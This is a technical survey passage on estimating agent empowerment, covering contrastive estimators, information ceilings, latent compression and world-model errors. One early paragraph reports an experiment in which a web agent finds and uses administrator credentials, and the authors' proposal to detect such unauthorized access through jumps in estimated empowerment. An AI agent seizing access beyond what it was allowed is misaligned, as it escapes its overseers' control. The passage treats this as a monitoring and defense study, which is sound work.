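*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) applies contrastive estimation to agents that read and write text. Many sentences can describe the same situation, so counting how often each observation follows each action doesn't work. The paper's method, EELMA, converts observations and actions into vectors with a pretrained text encoder and a small trainable network. It then trains two InfoNCE scores, one with the action and one without, and subtracts one from the other. The encoders follow ESR, a method that uses such representations to estimate a human's influence.

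EELMA measures effective empowerment as the information that the agent's next action carries about a later state, averaged over the states the agent visits. This is a narrower sense of the term than the skill methods use, and it involves no search for better behaviour. States where the agent's action never varies contribute nothing, so Song and colleagues collected trajectories with many different goals.

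The first tests of EELMA used text versions of a gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where empowerment can also be calculated directly by counting the underlying states. EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the direct calculation. Paraphrasing the observations made counting text strings much less accurate, but EELMA's results stayed close to its earlier ones.

Estimated empowerment also tracked average task reward across prompts, memory lengths and language models. Removing the instruction to reason step by step reduced estimated empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle, and rewards fell too. On WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites, the correlation between estimated empowerment and reward across GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3 was 0.83 to 0.94 in three of the four domains. In the fourth, a shopping site, the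 relationship was flat, possibly because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigation. With only three models, these correlations are weak evidence of a general relationship.

On a modified site, the agent had to find a username and password before it could use the administrator's panel. Typing valid credentials scored 0.365 bits on average, compared with −0.127 for invalid ones. Song and colleagues suggest using such jumps to spot an agent gaining access it shouldn't have, without having to list dangerous actions in advance.

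The negative figure indicates an error in the estimate, since the exact average for an action is a KL divergence and can't be below zero. The offset is a likely cause. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their subtraction leaves the difference between two offsets, which need not average to zero. The difference between two InfoNCE objectives is also not a lower bound, even though each objective is.

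EELMA also doesn't receive the agent's goal, so it can count correlations caused by the goal as influence. Suppose an agent heading for the red room first writes "red" in its notes. The note predicts where the agent will end up even if writing it has no effect, because the goal caused both. This may be acceptable for judging an agent's overall ability to reach goals, but it doesn't isolate the effect of one action.

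### Sampling limits

An InfoNCE estimate with one real candidate and N alternatives has the form

log(N + 1) + log(probability given to the real candidate).

The second term is never positive, so the estimate can't exceed log(N + 1). With eight candidates, the estimate is at most 3 bits, even if the true information is 30 bits. Skill methods are also limited by the number of skills, because identifying one of K skills conveys at most log K. This second limit is a property of the chosen channel, not a sampling error.

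| Estimator | Source of the ceiling | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues' InfoNCE baseline | 7 alternative actions | 3.0 bits |
| Their invented-label baseline | 15 skills | 3.9 bits |
| Their own method | 50 skills | 5.6 bits |
| SEE | 1,024 skills compared | 10 bits |

A ceiling on the estimate can hide differences between states. On the open grid from earlier, an agent can reach 1,013 cells in 22 steps and 1,105 in 23. An estimator limited to 10 bits can't distinguish an open plain from a walled area with 1,024 reachable cells, however far the plain extends. Comparing more candidates raises the ceiling, but each extra bit requires twice as many.

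Changing the formula removes this ceiling but not the underlying problem. David McAllester and Karl Stratos proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2020) that any lower bound that holds with high confidence for every possible distribution can grow only in proportion to log N, where N is now the total number of samples. By reasoning similar to the birthday problem, if a variable has far more than N² equally likely values, N samples will probably contain no repeats. The samples then look the same whether the variable has a trillion values or a trillion trillion, so no method can safely report the larger entropy. When an outcome copies its input exactly, the mutual information equals that entropy, so lower bounds on it have the same limit.

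The theorem allows larger estimates only if they rest on assumptions about the distribution, such as a Gaussian channel, or come without a guarantee. The Donsker-Varadhan baseline has no guarantee. It depends on the average of an exponential over mismatched pairs, and if a small sample misses the rare pairs with very high scores, the estimate becomes far too large.

### Compared with simulating futures

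In a 100-step simulation, each prediction is the input to the next, so small errors can accumulate. A classifier trained on real pairs of present and future states avoids this, because the recorded future state is correct no matter how far ahead it is. Temporal-difference learning also avoids simulating paths, but its errors can still accumulate because it trains each prediction on another prediction. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a consistent error in every update can grow up to a hundredfold.

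Despite their advantage, the classifiers learn only from what recorded agents went on to do. If every recorded agent that picked up a key then dropped it, a classifier would learn that picking up the key leads nowhere new. A transition model trained on the same recordings, plus others in which agents opened doors with keys, could combine the two steps and predict that picking up the key can lead to a new room. Garg and colleagues' method could in principle do the same, because its recursion also joins separate steps.

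Neither approach has direct evidence about an action that is absent from the data, but both networks will still output a number for it based on what they learned from similar cases. If the world model has a decoder, one can inspect the predicted result and may notice that it is absurd, but a similarity score can't be inspected in this way. A world model also makes it easier to change what empowerment is measured over. One can use the same simulated futures to recompute empowerment over the ball's position instead of the robot's, while SEE would need a new classifier and new skills.

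## What latent compression does to the estimate

Simulated futures, Gaussian formulas and contrastive classifiers can all estimate empowerment from an encoder's output, but none of them can restore a distinction that the encoder has removed. The effect on the estimate depends on whether the lost distinction was between two outcomes or two starting situations. To isolate these effects, we assume for now that the latent dynamics are otherwise exact, meaning that the model gives each latent outcome its true frequency for every latent state and action.

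### Merging outcomes

Suppose a robot can, in a single action, move to any of four cells and either flip a lamp or leave it alone. It can bring about eight results, so its empowerment is 3 bits. If the encoder records the robot's position but not the lamp, the eight results map to four latent states, and empowerment in the latent space is 2 bits.

Encoding an outcome can lower empowerment in this way but can't raise it. This follows from the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing a variable cannot increase the information it carries about another. Let S′ be the full outcome and Z′ the encoder's output, and hold the starting state s and the source distribution fixed. One can then split the information that S′ and Z′ jointly carry about the action in either order:

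I(A; S′, Z′ | s) = I(A; S′ | s) + I(A; Z′ | S′, s) = I(A; S′ | s),

I(A; S′, Z′ | s) = I(A; Z′ | s) + I(A; S′ | Z′, s) ≥ I(A; Z′ | s).

In the first line, I(A; Z′ | S′, s) is zero because the encoder computes Z′ from S′ alone, so Z′ adds no information about the action once S′ is known. Together the two lines give I(A; Z′ | s) ≤ I(A; S′ | s). This inequality holds for every source distribution, including the one that maximizes I(A; Z′ | s), so it also holds for the capacities.

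The amount lost is I(A; S′ | Z′, s), the information about the action that is in the full outcome but not in the latent state. It is zero if the encoder removes only details that don't help identify the action. An encoder can therefore discard most of an image, such as the wallpaper and the weather outside, without changing the estimate.

An encoder can lower the empowerment estimate by discarding something the agent can't affect. For example, suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at each end of the stairs. A neighbour flips the far switch at random, and the agent decides whether to flip the near one. The camera shows the lamp and the far switch. Someone who sees both can work out what the agent did, so the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. Someone who sees only the lamp learns nothing about the agent's choice, because the lamp is equally likely to be on or off whatever the agent does. An encoder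 that drops the far switch therefore reduces the estimate to zero.

Merging outcomes also lowers the estimate more in some places than in others. In the room with the lamp, the estimate falls from 3 bits to 2. In a room with no lamp but five reachable cells, it stays at 2.32 bits. An agent following the estimates would leave the room with the lamp for the other room, where it has less influence.

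### Merging starting states

One latent state can also stand for several real situations. Its channel is then the average of their channels, weighted by how often each situation occurs among the data with that latent state:

p(z′ | z, a) = Σ p(s | z) p(z′ | s, a).

This assumes that whatever chose the recorded actions had no access to the missing information. Otherwise the weights would also depend on the action, and an action could appear to cause outcomes it is only correlated with, as carrying an umbrella is with rain.

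To see what averaging does to empowerment, suppose an observer learns which situation s the agent was in. The source chooses its actions from z alone, so s by itself says nothing about the action, and

I(A; Z′ | z) ≤ I(A; Z′, S | z) = Σ p(s | z) I(A; Z′ | s) ≤ Σ p(s | z) E(s).

The last step uses the inequality for merged outcomes and the fact that no source can transmit more information than the capacity in a given situation. Capacity is therefore convex in the channel, meaning that the capacity of a mixture of channels is at most the average of their capacities, weighted in the same proportions. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) explains why: knowing the context can't reduce an agent's empowerment, because the agent could always ignore it.

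The switch whose wiring is reversed in half of all situations is the extreme case, because averaging reduces its estimated empowerment from 1 bit to zero. If the wiring is reversed in a quarter of the merged situations, the estimate is 0.19 bits, and if it is reversed in a tenth of them, the estimate is 0.53 bits. The switch that fails at random one time in ten also gets 0.53 bits, because a perfectly reliable switch with hidden wiring can't be distinguished from an unreliable one using the latent states alone.

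These figures also depend on where the behaviour policy collected the data. If it spends more time among the normally wired switches, the estimate rises even though no switch has changed.

The inequality means that the estimate can't exceed the average empowerment over the merged situations, but it can still be too high for one of them. Suppose half the switches work perfectly and half are jammed in the down position. Empowerment is 1 bit with a working switch and 0 bits with a jammed one, so the average is 0.5 bits. In the merged channel, pushing down always leaves the switch down, while pushing up puts it up half the time. That channel has a capacity of 0.32 bits, so the estimate is too low for an agent with a working switch and too high for one with a jammed switch.

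Even the limit on the average can fail when predictions are chained together. For example, a latent state might record a robot's position but not whether it carries a key. If nine out of ten recorded robots at a locked door have a key, the model correctly predicts that pushing the door opens it 90% of the time. But if a robot starts in a part of the building with no keys, the simulation still walks it to the door and opens the door nine times in ten, so the estimate includes influence that the robot can't have. This happens even though each one-step prediction is right on average, because the average over all recorded robots at the door doesn't apply to those that come from an area without keys.

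Klyubin and colleagues measured how context affected the empowerment of a real robot, Sony's AIBO dog. It tilted its head to a random angle every two seconds while an infra-red sensor in the head measured the distance to whatever was in front. For stretches of 100 actions at a time, a book was in front of the robot, which changed how the tilt affected the reading. The calculated empowerment depended on how finely they divided the angles and distances, ranging from 0.52 to 2.03 bits when the calculation ignored the book and from 0.61 to 2.15 bits when it included it.

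They then searched for a two-state memory that the robot could update from its own actions and sensor readings, and that would maximize its empowerment. When knowing about the book clearly raised empowerment, the search usually found a memory that raised it nearly as much. In effect, the robot could learn to detect the book because the book changed what its actions did. Later work on world models uses the same idea on a larger scale.

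### What reconstruction training removes

Most world models learn their latent states by reconstructing images, and the usual loss adds up squared errors over all the pixels. In a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, a ball might cover four pixels and differ from its surroundings by 1 unit of brightness. Leaving out the ball then adds 4 to the loss. If the whole image also flickers by 0.05 units, leaving out the flicker adds 4,096 × 0.05², or about 10.2. A latent state with too little room for both gets a lower loss by keeping the flicker, even if the agent can kick the ball but can't affect the light.

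*Contextual Graph Representations for Task-Driven 3D Perception and Planning* (2026) argues that a loss that weights all pixels equally barely penalizes a model for neglecting a small but important part of the state. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) say in *R2-Dreamer* that backgrounds dominate the training signal in this way and lead models to ignore small objects that matter for the task.

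The KL term can make the problem worse. If the decoder has unit variance, leaving out the ball adds 2 nats per image to the loss. Recording which of 1,024 places the ball is in adds up to 6.9 nats, at least until the transition model has learned to predict its motion. Early in training, the loss can therefore be lower without the ball, and a model that never represents the ball can't learn how it moves. Das and colleagues multiply the KL term by a factor β to remedy poor dynamics, but this also multiplies the penalty for recording the ball, so it could remove small objects.

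Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, looked for such failures in five agents that learn to play Pong inside a world model. They froze each agent's trained model and let an independently trained player control the game it generated. The ball sometimes vanished in the model of DreamerV3, a recent member of the Dreamer family, and the player's own paddle sometimes vanished in DIAMOND's model. They then trained new players from scratch inside the frozen models and tested them in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21. DIAMOND's score fell from 19.7 to −9.6, DreamerV3's fell from −5.5 to −20.9, and the other three fell by about 30 points or more.

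When an object vanishes, compression may have removed it, or the transition model may have lost it later. DIAMOND predicts images directly, so a compressed latent state can't explain its missing paddle. To test whether the ball had received too little weight in training, Lu and colleagues trained new copies of the models on a fixed recording, with and without an extra loss for errors in the ball's region. This loss is averaged over the region, so its size doesn't depend on how few pixels the ball covers. The table gives a typical failure of each original model and the scores of players trained inside the new copies.

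| World model | Failure in the original | Without ball loss | With ball loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Ball vanishes | −19.2 | −13.4 |
| DIAMOND | Player's paddle vanishes | −9.6 | −1.0 |
| TWISTER | Ball and paddle collide wrongly | −20.3 | −8.3 |
| Simulus | Ball reverses for no reason | −16.8 | −5.1 |
| STORM | Paddle responds wrongly to actions | −21.0 | −21.0 |

The improvement in four of the five models is better evidence for the weighting explanation than the missing balls are. The size of the gains is less certain, because each score is an average over only three training runs and Lu and colleagues chose the weight of the extra loss by its score on this same test. All the players still scored far below 21, so the weighting is only part of the problem.

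If the paddle vanishes, the player's actions may have no visible effect, and the empowerment estimate can drop to zero. If only the ball vanishes, the paddle still moves, so the estimate looks plausible on an empowerment map even though it omits the player's influence over where the ball goes.

Capacity matters as well as weighting. In *Drama* (2024), a small world model of the game Breakout often left the ball out of its imagined frames, while a larger version usually kept it. The small model did keep the ball in Pong, which has no coloured bricks to record. Large models can lose a ball too. *IntPhys 2* (2025) describes a clip in which Cosmos, NVIDIA's video model, stopped reconstructing a ball after a few frames although the ball was still visible in the input. The paper speculates that the compression stage lost the ball because it was small, but the clip was also unlike Cosmos's training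 data.

Morihira and colleagues removed the decoder. Their method trains each feature of the latent state to correlate with the matching feature of the image encoding and not with the others. It standardises all the features first, so one that describes a small object can count as much as one that describes the background. Its largest gains over DreamerV3 came on control tasks in which they had shrunk the important objects. In one, a jointed arm has to reach a target a third of its usual size. Leaving the target out of the latent state would ruin the arm's score, but it wouldn't change the arm's empowerment, because the arm can't move the target. Good scores on such tasks therefore don't show that a latent state preserves what the agent can influence.

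### Training the latent state to keep what actions affect

Bharadhwaj, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Information Prioritization through Empowerment in Visual Model-Based RL*, use an empowerment term to decide what the latent state should keep. Their method, InfoPower, assumes that the world's state has three parts:

- the controllable part, such as a robot's joints and the objects it can move;
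- a part that actions don't affect but that influences the reward and the later controllable state;
- distractors, which influence neither.

The latent state Z is too small to hold everything in the image O. InfoPower maximises the information between the two, but only subject to a constraint:

maximise Σ I(O_t; Z_t), subject to Σ [ F_t + I(A_{t−1}; Z_t | Z_{t−1}) + I(R_t; Z_t) ] ≥ c₀.

Here F_t is higher for latent states that the model can predict from the previous state and action, and R_t is the reward. Training increases the weight on the bracketed terms while their total is below c₀, so this information takes priority over the rest of the image. A contrastive estimate of I(O_t; Z_t) replaces reconstruction, so the model doesn't need a decoder that reproduces every pixel.

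The middle term in the bracket is the empowerment term. InfoPower estimates it with the Barber and Agakov bound, in which a network q, here called an inverse model, predicts the action from the latent states before and after it. The encoder was fixed in earlier sections, but here it learns along with q, and the term rewards it for keeping information that helps recover the action, such as the state of a robot's joints but not a film playing behind the robot. The term is not quite empowerment, because the actions come from the current policy rather than the best source distribution.

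InfoPower also adds the term to the policy's objective, to encourage the agent to explore parts of the world it can control. The published algorithm includes only ln q and leaves out the other part of the bound, the entropy of the policy's actions. Alone, ln q would reward an agent for always taking the same action, which is easy to predict but reveals no influence.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of control tasks, after replacing the plain backgrounds with videos. The video changed every 50 steps, and in about a third of the videos a similar robot moved behind the one being controlled. They report up to 20% higher returns than earlier methods after a million steps, and 30% better sample efficiency at 100,000 steps. The next table gives returns after a million steps on one task, in which a two-legged walker must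 stand, with video windows of three sizes. C-Dreamer is a contrastive version of Dreamer without the empowerment term.

| Video window | Dreamer | C-Dreamer | InfoPower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 pixels | 240 | 590 | 650 |
| 40 × 40 pixels | 197 | 550 | 644 |
| 64 × 64 pixels (whole image) | 157 | 485 | 624 |

Removing the decoder accounts for most of the improvement over Dreamer. InfoPower leads C-Dreamer by only 60 points with the smallest window, less than the standard deviation of InfoPower's own runs, but the lead grows to 139 points when the video fills the background. One would expect this pattern if the empowerment term helps the model ignore distractors.

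The gains were smaller with grey videos of driving, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues think are easier to ignore. InfoPower scored 630 on a running task, compared with 602 for TIA, a method that models the distractors separately. The hardest test had a shifted copy of the same robot moving in the background. The copy looks just like the controlled robot, so the only way to tell them apart is to notice which one responds to the actions. The empowerment term should help with this, and InfoPower did beat the best alternative on the walking task, with a return of 278 against 164 after a million steps. But most of the difficulty remained, since InfoPower had reached 972 on the same task in fewer steps with the driving videos.

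Some of InfoPower's advantage also came from exploration. When Bharadhwaj and colleagues kept the empowerment term in representation learning but removed it from the policy's objective, returns were lower, mostly in the first 200,000 steps.

They also offer a proof that maximising the empowerment term recovers the controllable part of the state. By the data-processing inequality, the latent state can't carry more information about the action than the controllable part does. An encoder that keeps exactly that part reaches this maximum, but other encoders can too. In the earlier experiment with a box on a grid, you can always tell from the agent's new position which way it has just moved, whether or not it pushed the box. An encoder that ignores the box therefore gets a perfect score from a one-step inverse model. Empowerment calculated from its latent states would miss the rise near the box,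 as it did with the sensor that registered only the agent's position. InfoPower's contrastive term might still preserve the box if the latent state has room for it, but the empowerment term doesn't reward the encoder for keeping it.

### Predicting actions over several steps

Using an inverse model that spans more steps can solve the problem of the box. Suppose the box is directly to the agent's right. The agent ends where it began whether it steps right and then left or left and then right, but the box moves only in the first case. After two steps, the first action can be inferred only from the box's position, so a two-step inverse model needs that position to predict the action.

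Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, built a method on this kind of prediction, called AC-State. They divide the world into a control-endogenous part, which the agent can affect or which affects its control, and an exogenous part, which never interacts with the agent. An obstacle in a robot arm's way belongs to the first part even if the arm can't move it. The encoder f and a prediction network together minimise

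−ln P( a_t | f(x_t), f(x_{t+k}), k ),

where x_t is the current image and k is a randomly chosen number of steps. Only the first action has to be predictable, not the whole sequence. A bottleneck limits the number of distinct codes, so that among encoders that predict equally well, training favours the one with the fewest. Without it, the encoder could simply copy the image.

An encoder trained with a one-step inverse model can give the same code to places that are far apart. In a corridor with nine positions, for instance, it could label them 1, 2, 3 repeatedly. A change from 1 to 2, 2 to 3 or 3 to 1 always means a step to the right, so the model can predict the direction of every step from the codes, even though each code stands for three positions. Empowerment in that latent space cannot exceed log2 3 = 1.58 bits, even over a horizon long enough to reach all nine positions, where the true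 value would be 3.17 bits.

Lamb and colleagues found a similar confusion with a real robot arm that moved between nine positions, with a television, flashing lights and people in the background. They collected 14,000 samples over six hours. An autoencoder merged positions that looked alike, and a one-step inverse model merged three positions that were far apart, as their theory predicted. AC-State kept all nine separate. When they trained another network to reconstruct the scene from AC-State's codes, the arm appeared in the right place and the television screen was blank.

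AC-State comes with a proof that, with unlimited data, it finds the whole control-endogenous state and nothing else. The proof requires a finite number of states, deterministic effects of actions, and a route from every state to every other, which excludes irreversible changes such as breaking an object. The policy that collects the data must also try enough actions in every state and choose them independently of the exogenous part. If a robot turned left whenever a dog appeared on the television, the picture would help to predict its actions, and the encoder would keep information about the television. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) disputes the guarantee with a small counterexample, in which AC-State's codes don't contain enough information to predict where some sequences of actions lead. For empowerment, this means that the encoder has merged different starting states.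 The paper proposes training the encoder together with a model that predicts the next latent state.

### Separating what the agent controls from the rest

Other methods keep a full world model but divide its latent state into parts. In 2022, Tongzhou Wang and colleagues introduced Denoised MDPs, which build on the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of an agent acting in a world. The method classifies information by whether the agent controls it and whether it affects the reward, and keeps only what meets both conditions. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) points out that this tends to overlook uncontrollable factors even when they affect the reward.

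Discarding controllable things that don't affect the reward would be worse for estimating empowerment. If a robot's reward is for walking across a room, the latent state may omit the cups it could pick up on the way. The estimate then covers only influence over things that someone has chosen to reward, but empowerment is appealing largely because it doesn't need a reward.

Several systems from 2026 divide the latent state differently. In *CausalDreamer*, Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026) use the same two distinctions but keep all four groups, and only the two controllable groups receive the action. One could measure empowerment over both of these and ignore the reward. They built the system on Dreamer 4, a large video-based successor to DreamerV3, and report a 14% higher normalised score on tasks without distractors. But they left Dreamer 4's image encoder frozen, and it was trained on reconstruction,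 without actions or rewards. The data-processing inequality applies to this encoder too, so if it has dropped a small object, regrouping its output cannot recover it.

*CF-JEPA* (2026) needs neither rewards nor reconstruction. It splits the latent state into a controllable part, which receives the action, and an uncontrollable part, which changes separately, and it uses only the controllable part to choose actions. According to the paper, this works for background noise but not for things that interfere with the task directly, such as an object that blocks the view. Anything uncontrollable that changes what actions do causes a similar problem. For example, an agent can't control a gate that opens on a timer, but it can walk through only when the gate is open. If the controllable part has no information about the gate, it merges the open and closed situations, as in the hidden wiring example.

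*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) filters the image before it reaches the encoder. It lays a coarse grid over the image, dims the cells it classifies as irrelevant and reconstructs only the rest. Training penalizes the area it keeps. That penalty alone would lead it to dim everything, so an inverse model must also predict the last action from the change between successive encodings. TaskSense matched DreamerV3 on standard control tasks and outperformed it when there were distractions. *StarWM* (2026) uses a similar combination and reports that its grid of 8 by 8 cells can be too coarse for tiny objects. TaskSense's inverse model also covers only one step, so it has the same weakness with the box. It may dim a region that adds no information about the last action, even if the region contains something the agent could move.

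*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) weights each pixel by how much covering the area around it changes an existing controller's action. This preserves what the controller responds to, which isn't the same as what the agent could affect. For example, a driving controller may ignore the horn button, even though the agent could press it.

### Measuring with a latent state trained on actions

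In principle, training an encoder to raise an empowerment term does not push the term above its correct value, provided the encoder receives only the outcome. The data-processing inequality then prevents the true information in the encoder's output from exceeding the information in the outcome. A better encoder therefore moves the value up towards the correct one, just as a better planning distribution tightens the variational bound.

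InfoPower doesn't satisfy that condition. In its published algorithm, the network that computes the new latent state receives the previous latent state, the action and the new image, so it can copy the action directly into its output. The inverse model would then recover the action perfectly even if the robot's motors were unplugged. The other terms don't prevent this. The forward model also receives the action, so it can predict the copy, and the contrastive term penalises the copy only if it takes up room needed to encode the image. A recurrent world model's memory can also hold a trace of past actions, as an earlier section explained, but InfoPower's training objective rewards keeping one. A good score on a control task wouldn't reveal the problem. A direct test would be to disconnect the controls in the simulator and check that the estimate falls to zero.

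Limited data can also make the estimate too high. If every training image is unique, a sufficiently flexible encoder can memorise which action came before each one. On the training data, the estimate then equals the entropy of the actions, whatever their real effects. Klyubin and colleagues had a mild form of this problem with the AIBO robot. They searched for a memory that raised empowerment, but with a recording of 1,000 steps, the search could favour memories associated with the action by chance, so they subtracted a penalty for any such association. Anyone using a neural network should at least calculate the estimate on data not used to train the encoder or the inverse model.

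Held-out data can also reveal what the encoder has lost. One network predicts a sequence of actions from the latent states before and after it, and a second network does the same but also receives the final image. If the second network predicts better, the latent states lack information relevant to the agent's influence. The sequences need to be long enough to include cases like the box, where a single step reveals nothing.

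Even a valid estimate can be more accurate in some places than in others, because the encoder, like the approximate planning distribution, learns least about places the behaviour policy rarely visits. It may keep every detail of a corridor the robot uses daily and almost nothing about a workshop it has visited twice, which again biases the policy towards the corridor.

The choice of whose actions to predict matters even more. Lamb and colleagues tested AC-State in a world of nine mazes, each with its own agent moving at random. They trained the encoder on one agent's actions, and with 3,000 samples it recovered that agent's position almost perfectly and discarded the other eight. This was intended, since the other agents were only distractions. But the empowerment of any of those eight, measured in the same latent state, would be zero because their actions don't change it, even though each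 can move around its own maze as freely as the first.

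## What errors in the learned dynamics do to the estimate

A variational lower bound computed inside a learned model bounds the model's empowerment, and it can exceed the agent's real empowerment. For example, the switch that lands in the wrong position one time in ten gives an agent 0.53 bits. If the switch in the learned model fails only one time in a hundred, its capacity is 0.92 bits, and a well-trained planning network q will give a "lower bound" of 0.92 bits. The calculation can't reveal the mistake, because every sample comes from the model. Karl and colleagues list a "high-quality" dynamics model among the key assumptions of their method.

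The total error of an estimate Ê has two parts:

E_real − Ê = (E_real − E_model) + (E_model − Ê).

Both E_real and E_model measure outcomes in the latent space, so any losses from compression are additional. The gap E_model − Ê is never negative, and better training of q and the source distribution shrinks it. The gap E_real − E_model can have either sign, and training them on samples from the model can't reduce it. Better training can therefore make the estimate worse. For example, a poor q might give 0.5 bits for the modelled switch, which happens to be nearly right, and improving q would then raise the estimate to 0.92 bits.

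### Which errors raise the estimate and which lower it

| Error in the learned dynamics | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Too little noise | Too high |
| Invented effects of actions | Too high |
| Blurred predictions | Too low |
| Actions ignored | Too low |

For a single latent coordinate that the agent can push, the capacity is ½ log2(1 + 1/N) if the actions have a power of 1 and the noise has variance N. With a variance of 0.01, this is 3.33 bits. A model that learns half the true standard deviation gives 4.32 bits, and each further halving adds about one more bit, without limit. With ten such coordinates, each with its own power of 1, halving the standard deviation adds about ten bits. The ranking of states would not change if the model made this error equally everywhere, but a network usually estimates noise more accurately in some places than in others.

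Some models don't learn the noise. A network trained to minimise squared error outputs a single prediction, which one can read as the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) warns that this variance doesn't measure uncertainty, since it would stay at 1 even with unlimited data from a world without randomness. In the example above, using this variance would give an empowerment estimate of 0.5 bits instead of 3.33.

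When a learned model predicts effects that actions don't have, the reason is often an unobserved common cause. Rain makes people open umbrellas and also wets the pavement, so a model without data on rain may predict that opening an umbrella wets the pavement. This is a particular danger with recordings of people, whose actions respond to many things missing from the model's data.

Blurring lowers the estimate where small differences in action have large effects. When a ball sits on a narrow ridge, a slight push decides which side it rolls down. A smooth network tends to predict a position between the two valleys, with a wide variance, so its predictions for a left push and a right push are similar. A model can also ignore actions when the recordings are predictable without them. If a recorded robot always brakes at the same corner, the corner alone predicts the slowdown, and the model may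 learn nothing about the effect of braking.

Some errors don't change the estimate. For example, if a model swaps left and right throughout an open room, nearly all its predictions are wrong, but its empowerment estimate is still exactly right. Prediction error therefore doesn't reliably indicate the size or direction of the error in empowerment.

### The source distribution finds the mistakes

Calculating empowerment involves searching for the actions with the most distinctive results, and model errors can make an action's result look distinctive when it isn't. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. With a uniform distribution over actions, the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits, but the best distribution uses the odd action half the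 time and gives 1 bit. They present this as an advantage of empowerment over plain mutual information, and it is one if the odd action really leads to a different state. If it actually leads to the same state as the others, the true empowerment is zero, but the estimate is still 1 bit even though the model is right about 99% of the actions.

The odd action is also likely to be rare in the recordings, because data on a common action would have exposed the error. Over longer horizons, nearly all candidate action sequences are rare. With five actions, there are nearly ten million ten-step sequences, and a recording of 100,000 steps can contain at most about 1% of them, even counting every starting state. The search compares all of them, so it relies mostly on predictions that were never tested against data.

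Even unbiased errors in the learned channel raise the estimate on average, because capacity is a convex function of the channel. If the learned channels average to the true one, the average of their capacities is at least the true capacity. For example, suppose a broken switch ends up or down at random, whichever way the agent pushes it. A model learns from one trial of each push and assigns probability 1 to each observed result. The estimated empowerment is 1 bit if the two results differ, which happens half the time, and 0 bits if they match. The average estimate is therefore 0.5 bits, although the true empowerment is 0.

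### Errors add up along a simulated path

Errors accumulate over an n-step simulation, and how a method handles uncertainty from step to step can also bias the estimate. Jung and colleagues learned pendulum dynamics with Gaussian processes, which give a mean and a variance for each prediction. To predict several steps ahead, they passed only the mean from each step to the next and used the variance from the last step. They acknowledge that this tends to underestimate the variance, but considered the error negligible over the three to five steps they used.

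Counting only the last step's noise can inflate the estimate by more than a bit. Suppose each of five actions moves a coordinate by the action's own size, and each step adds noise with a variance of 0.01. The final position then has a noise variance of 0.05. If the five actions share a total power of 1, the capacity is 3.33 bits, but using only the last step's variance gives 4.48 bits. The excess is the same in every state in this example, but it would be larger in states where a system amplifies disturbances, such as when a pendulum is upright. Drawing a random sample at every step avoids this error.

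Latent models can also make errors that are harder to notice. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied Dreamer's recurrent state-space model on four simulated control tasks, with five training runs per task. They had the model predict 50 steps without observations, decoded the robot's body position from the latent states, and compared it with the position in a simulator that executed the same actions. They also trained five extra networks to predict the next latent state and used the networks' disagreement to measure the model's uncertainty.

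The position error grew during the imagined paths, but the disagreement among the five networks did not. On paths that began in unfamiliar states, the disagreement started high and quickly fell to the level seen on paths from familiar states. Berger and colleagues suggest that the latent dynamics pull imagined paths towards regions that the training data cover well, whether or not the real system would go there. The networks agree in those regions, so the paths look trustworthy. A comparable model that worked directly on joint positions and speeds became unstable when it started from an unfamiliar state, and its uncertainty rose along with its error. The evidence for the pull comes from two-dimensional plots, and Berger and colleagues call the pull an observation rather than a definitive finding.

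A learned model can pull imagined trajectories toward familiar states. Researchers have measured errors in position and reward, but this pull would also distort empowerment. If different action sequences all end in the same familiar region, the estimate is too low. If a fallen robot's imagined trajectories drift back to ordinary walking, where its actions have many effects, the estimate for lying on the ground is too high.

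### The policy goes where the estimate is too high

A behaviour policy that maximises estimated empowerment adds another round of selection. Suppose 100 states all have a true empowerment of 2 bits, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 bits. The highest of the 100 estimates will be about 2.75 bits on average. The policy will head for that state even though its true empowerment is the same as that of the others.

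The variational bound is looser in places the policy has rarely visited, because q is poor there, and this tends to keep the policy away from them. An error that inflates empowerment under the learned model instead draws the policy in. If the agent's new experience goes back into training, a visit exposes the error and the attraction fades. A model trained only on a fixed dataset never gets this correction, so the error can do lasting harm.

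An agent maximising empowerment should normally seek states where the future is uncertain but its own actions determine the outcome. Kobayashi (2026), in *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling*, points out that modelling errors may instead lead the agent to prioritise states where its intervention increases uncertainty.

Kobayashi's method of estimating empowerment suggests how this could happen. One learned model predicts the next state given the action, another predicts it without the action, and the score is the KL divergence between the two predictions. If the models were exact, the prediction without the action would be a mixture of the predictions for each action, and so at least as spread out on average. Two separately trained models may not satisfy this condition. If the model without the action predicts a standard deviation of 1, and the model with the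 action predicts the same mean but a standard deviation of 2, the score is 1.16 bits, even though acting has made the outcome less predictable. Kobayashi accepts this because favouring either more or less predictable outcomes encourages exploration, which is the method's purpose. It would be a serious fault in an estimate of influence. Computing the mixture from the transition model itself avoids the problem by keeping the two predictions consistent.

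### How far a small model error can move the capacity

Information theorists have worked out how much a channel's capacity can change when the channel changes a little. They often measure the change in the channel by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, or equivalently the largest difference in the probability of any event. Suppose this distance is at most δ for every action, and there are M possible outcomes.

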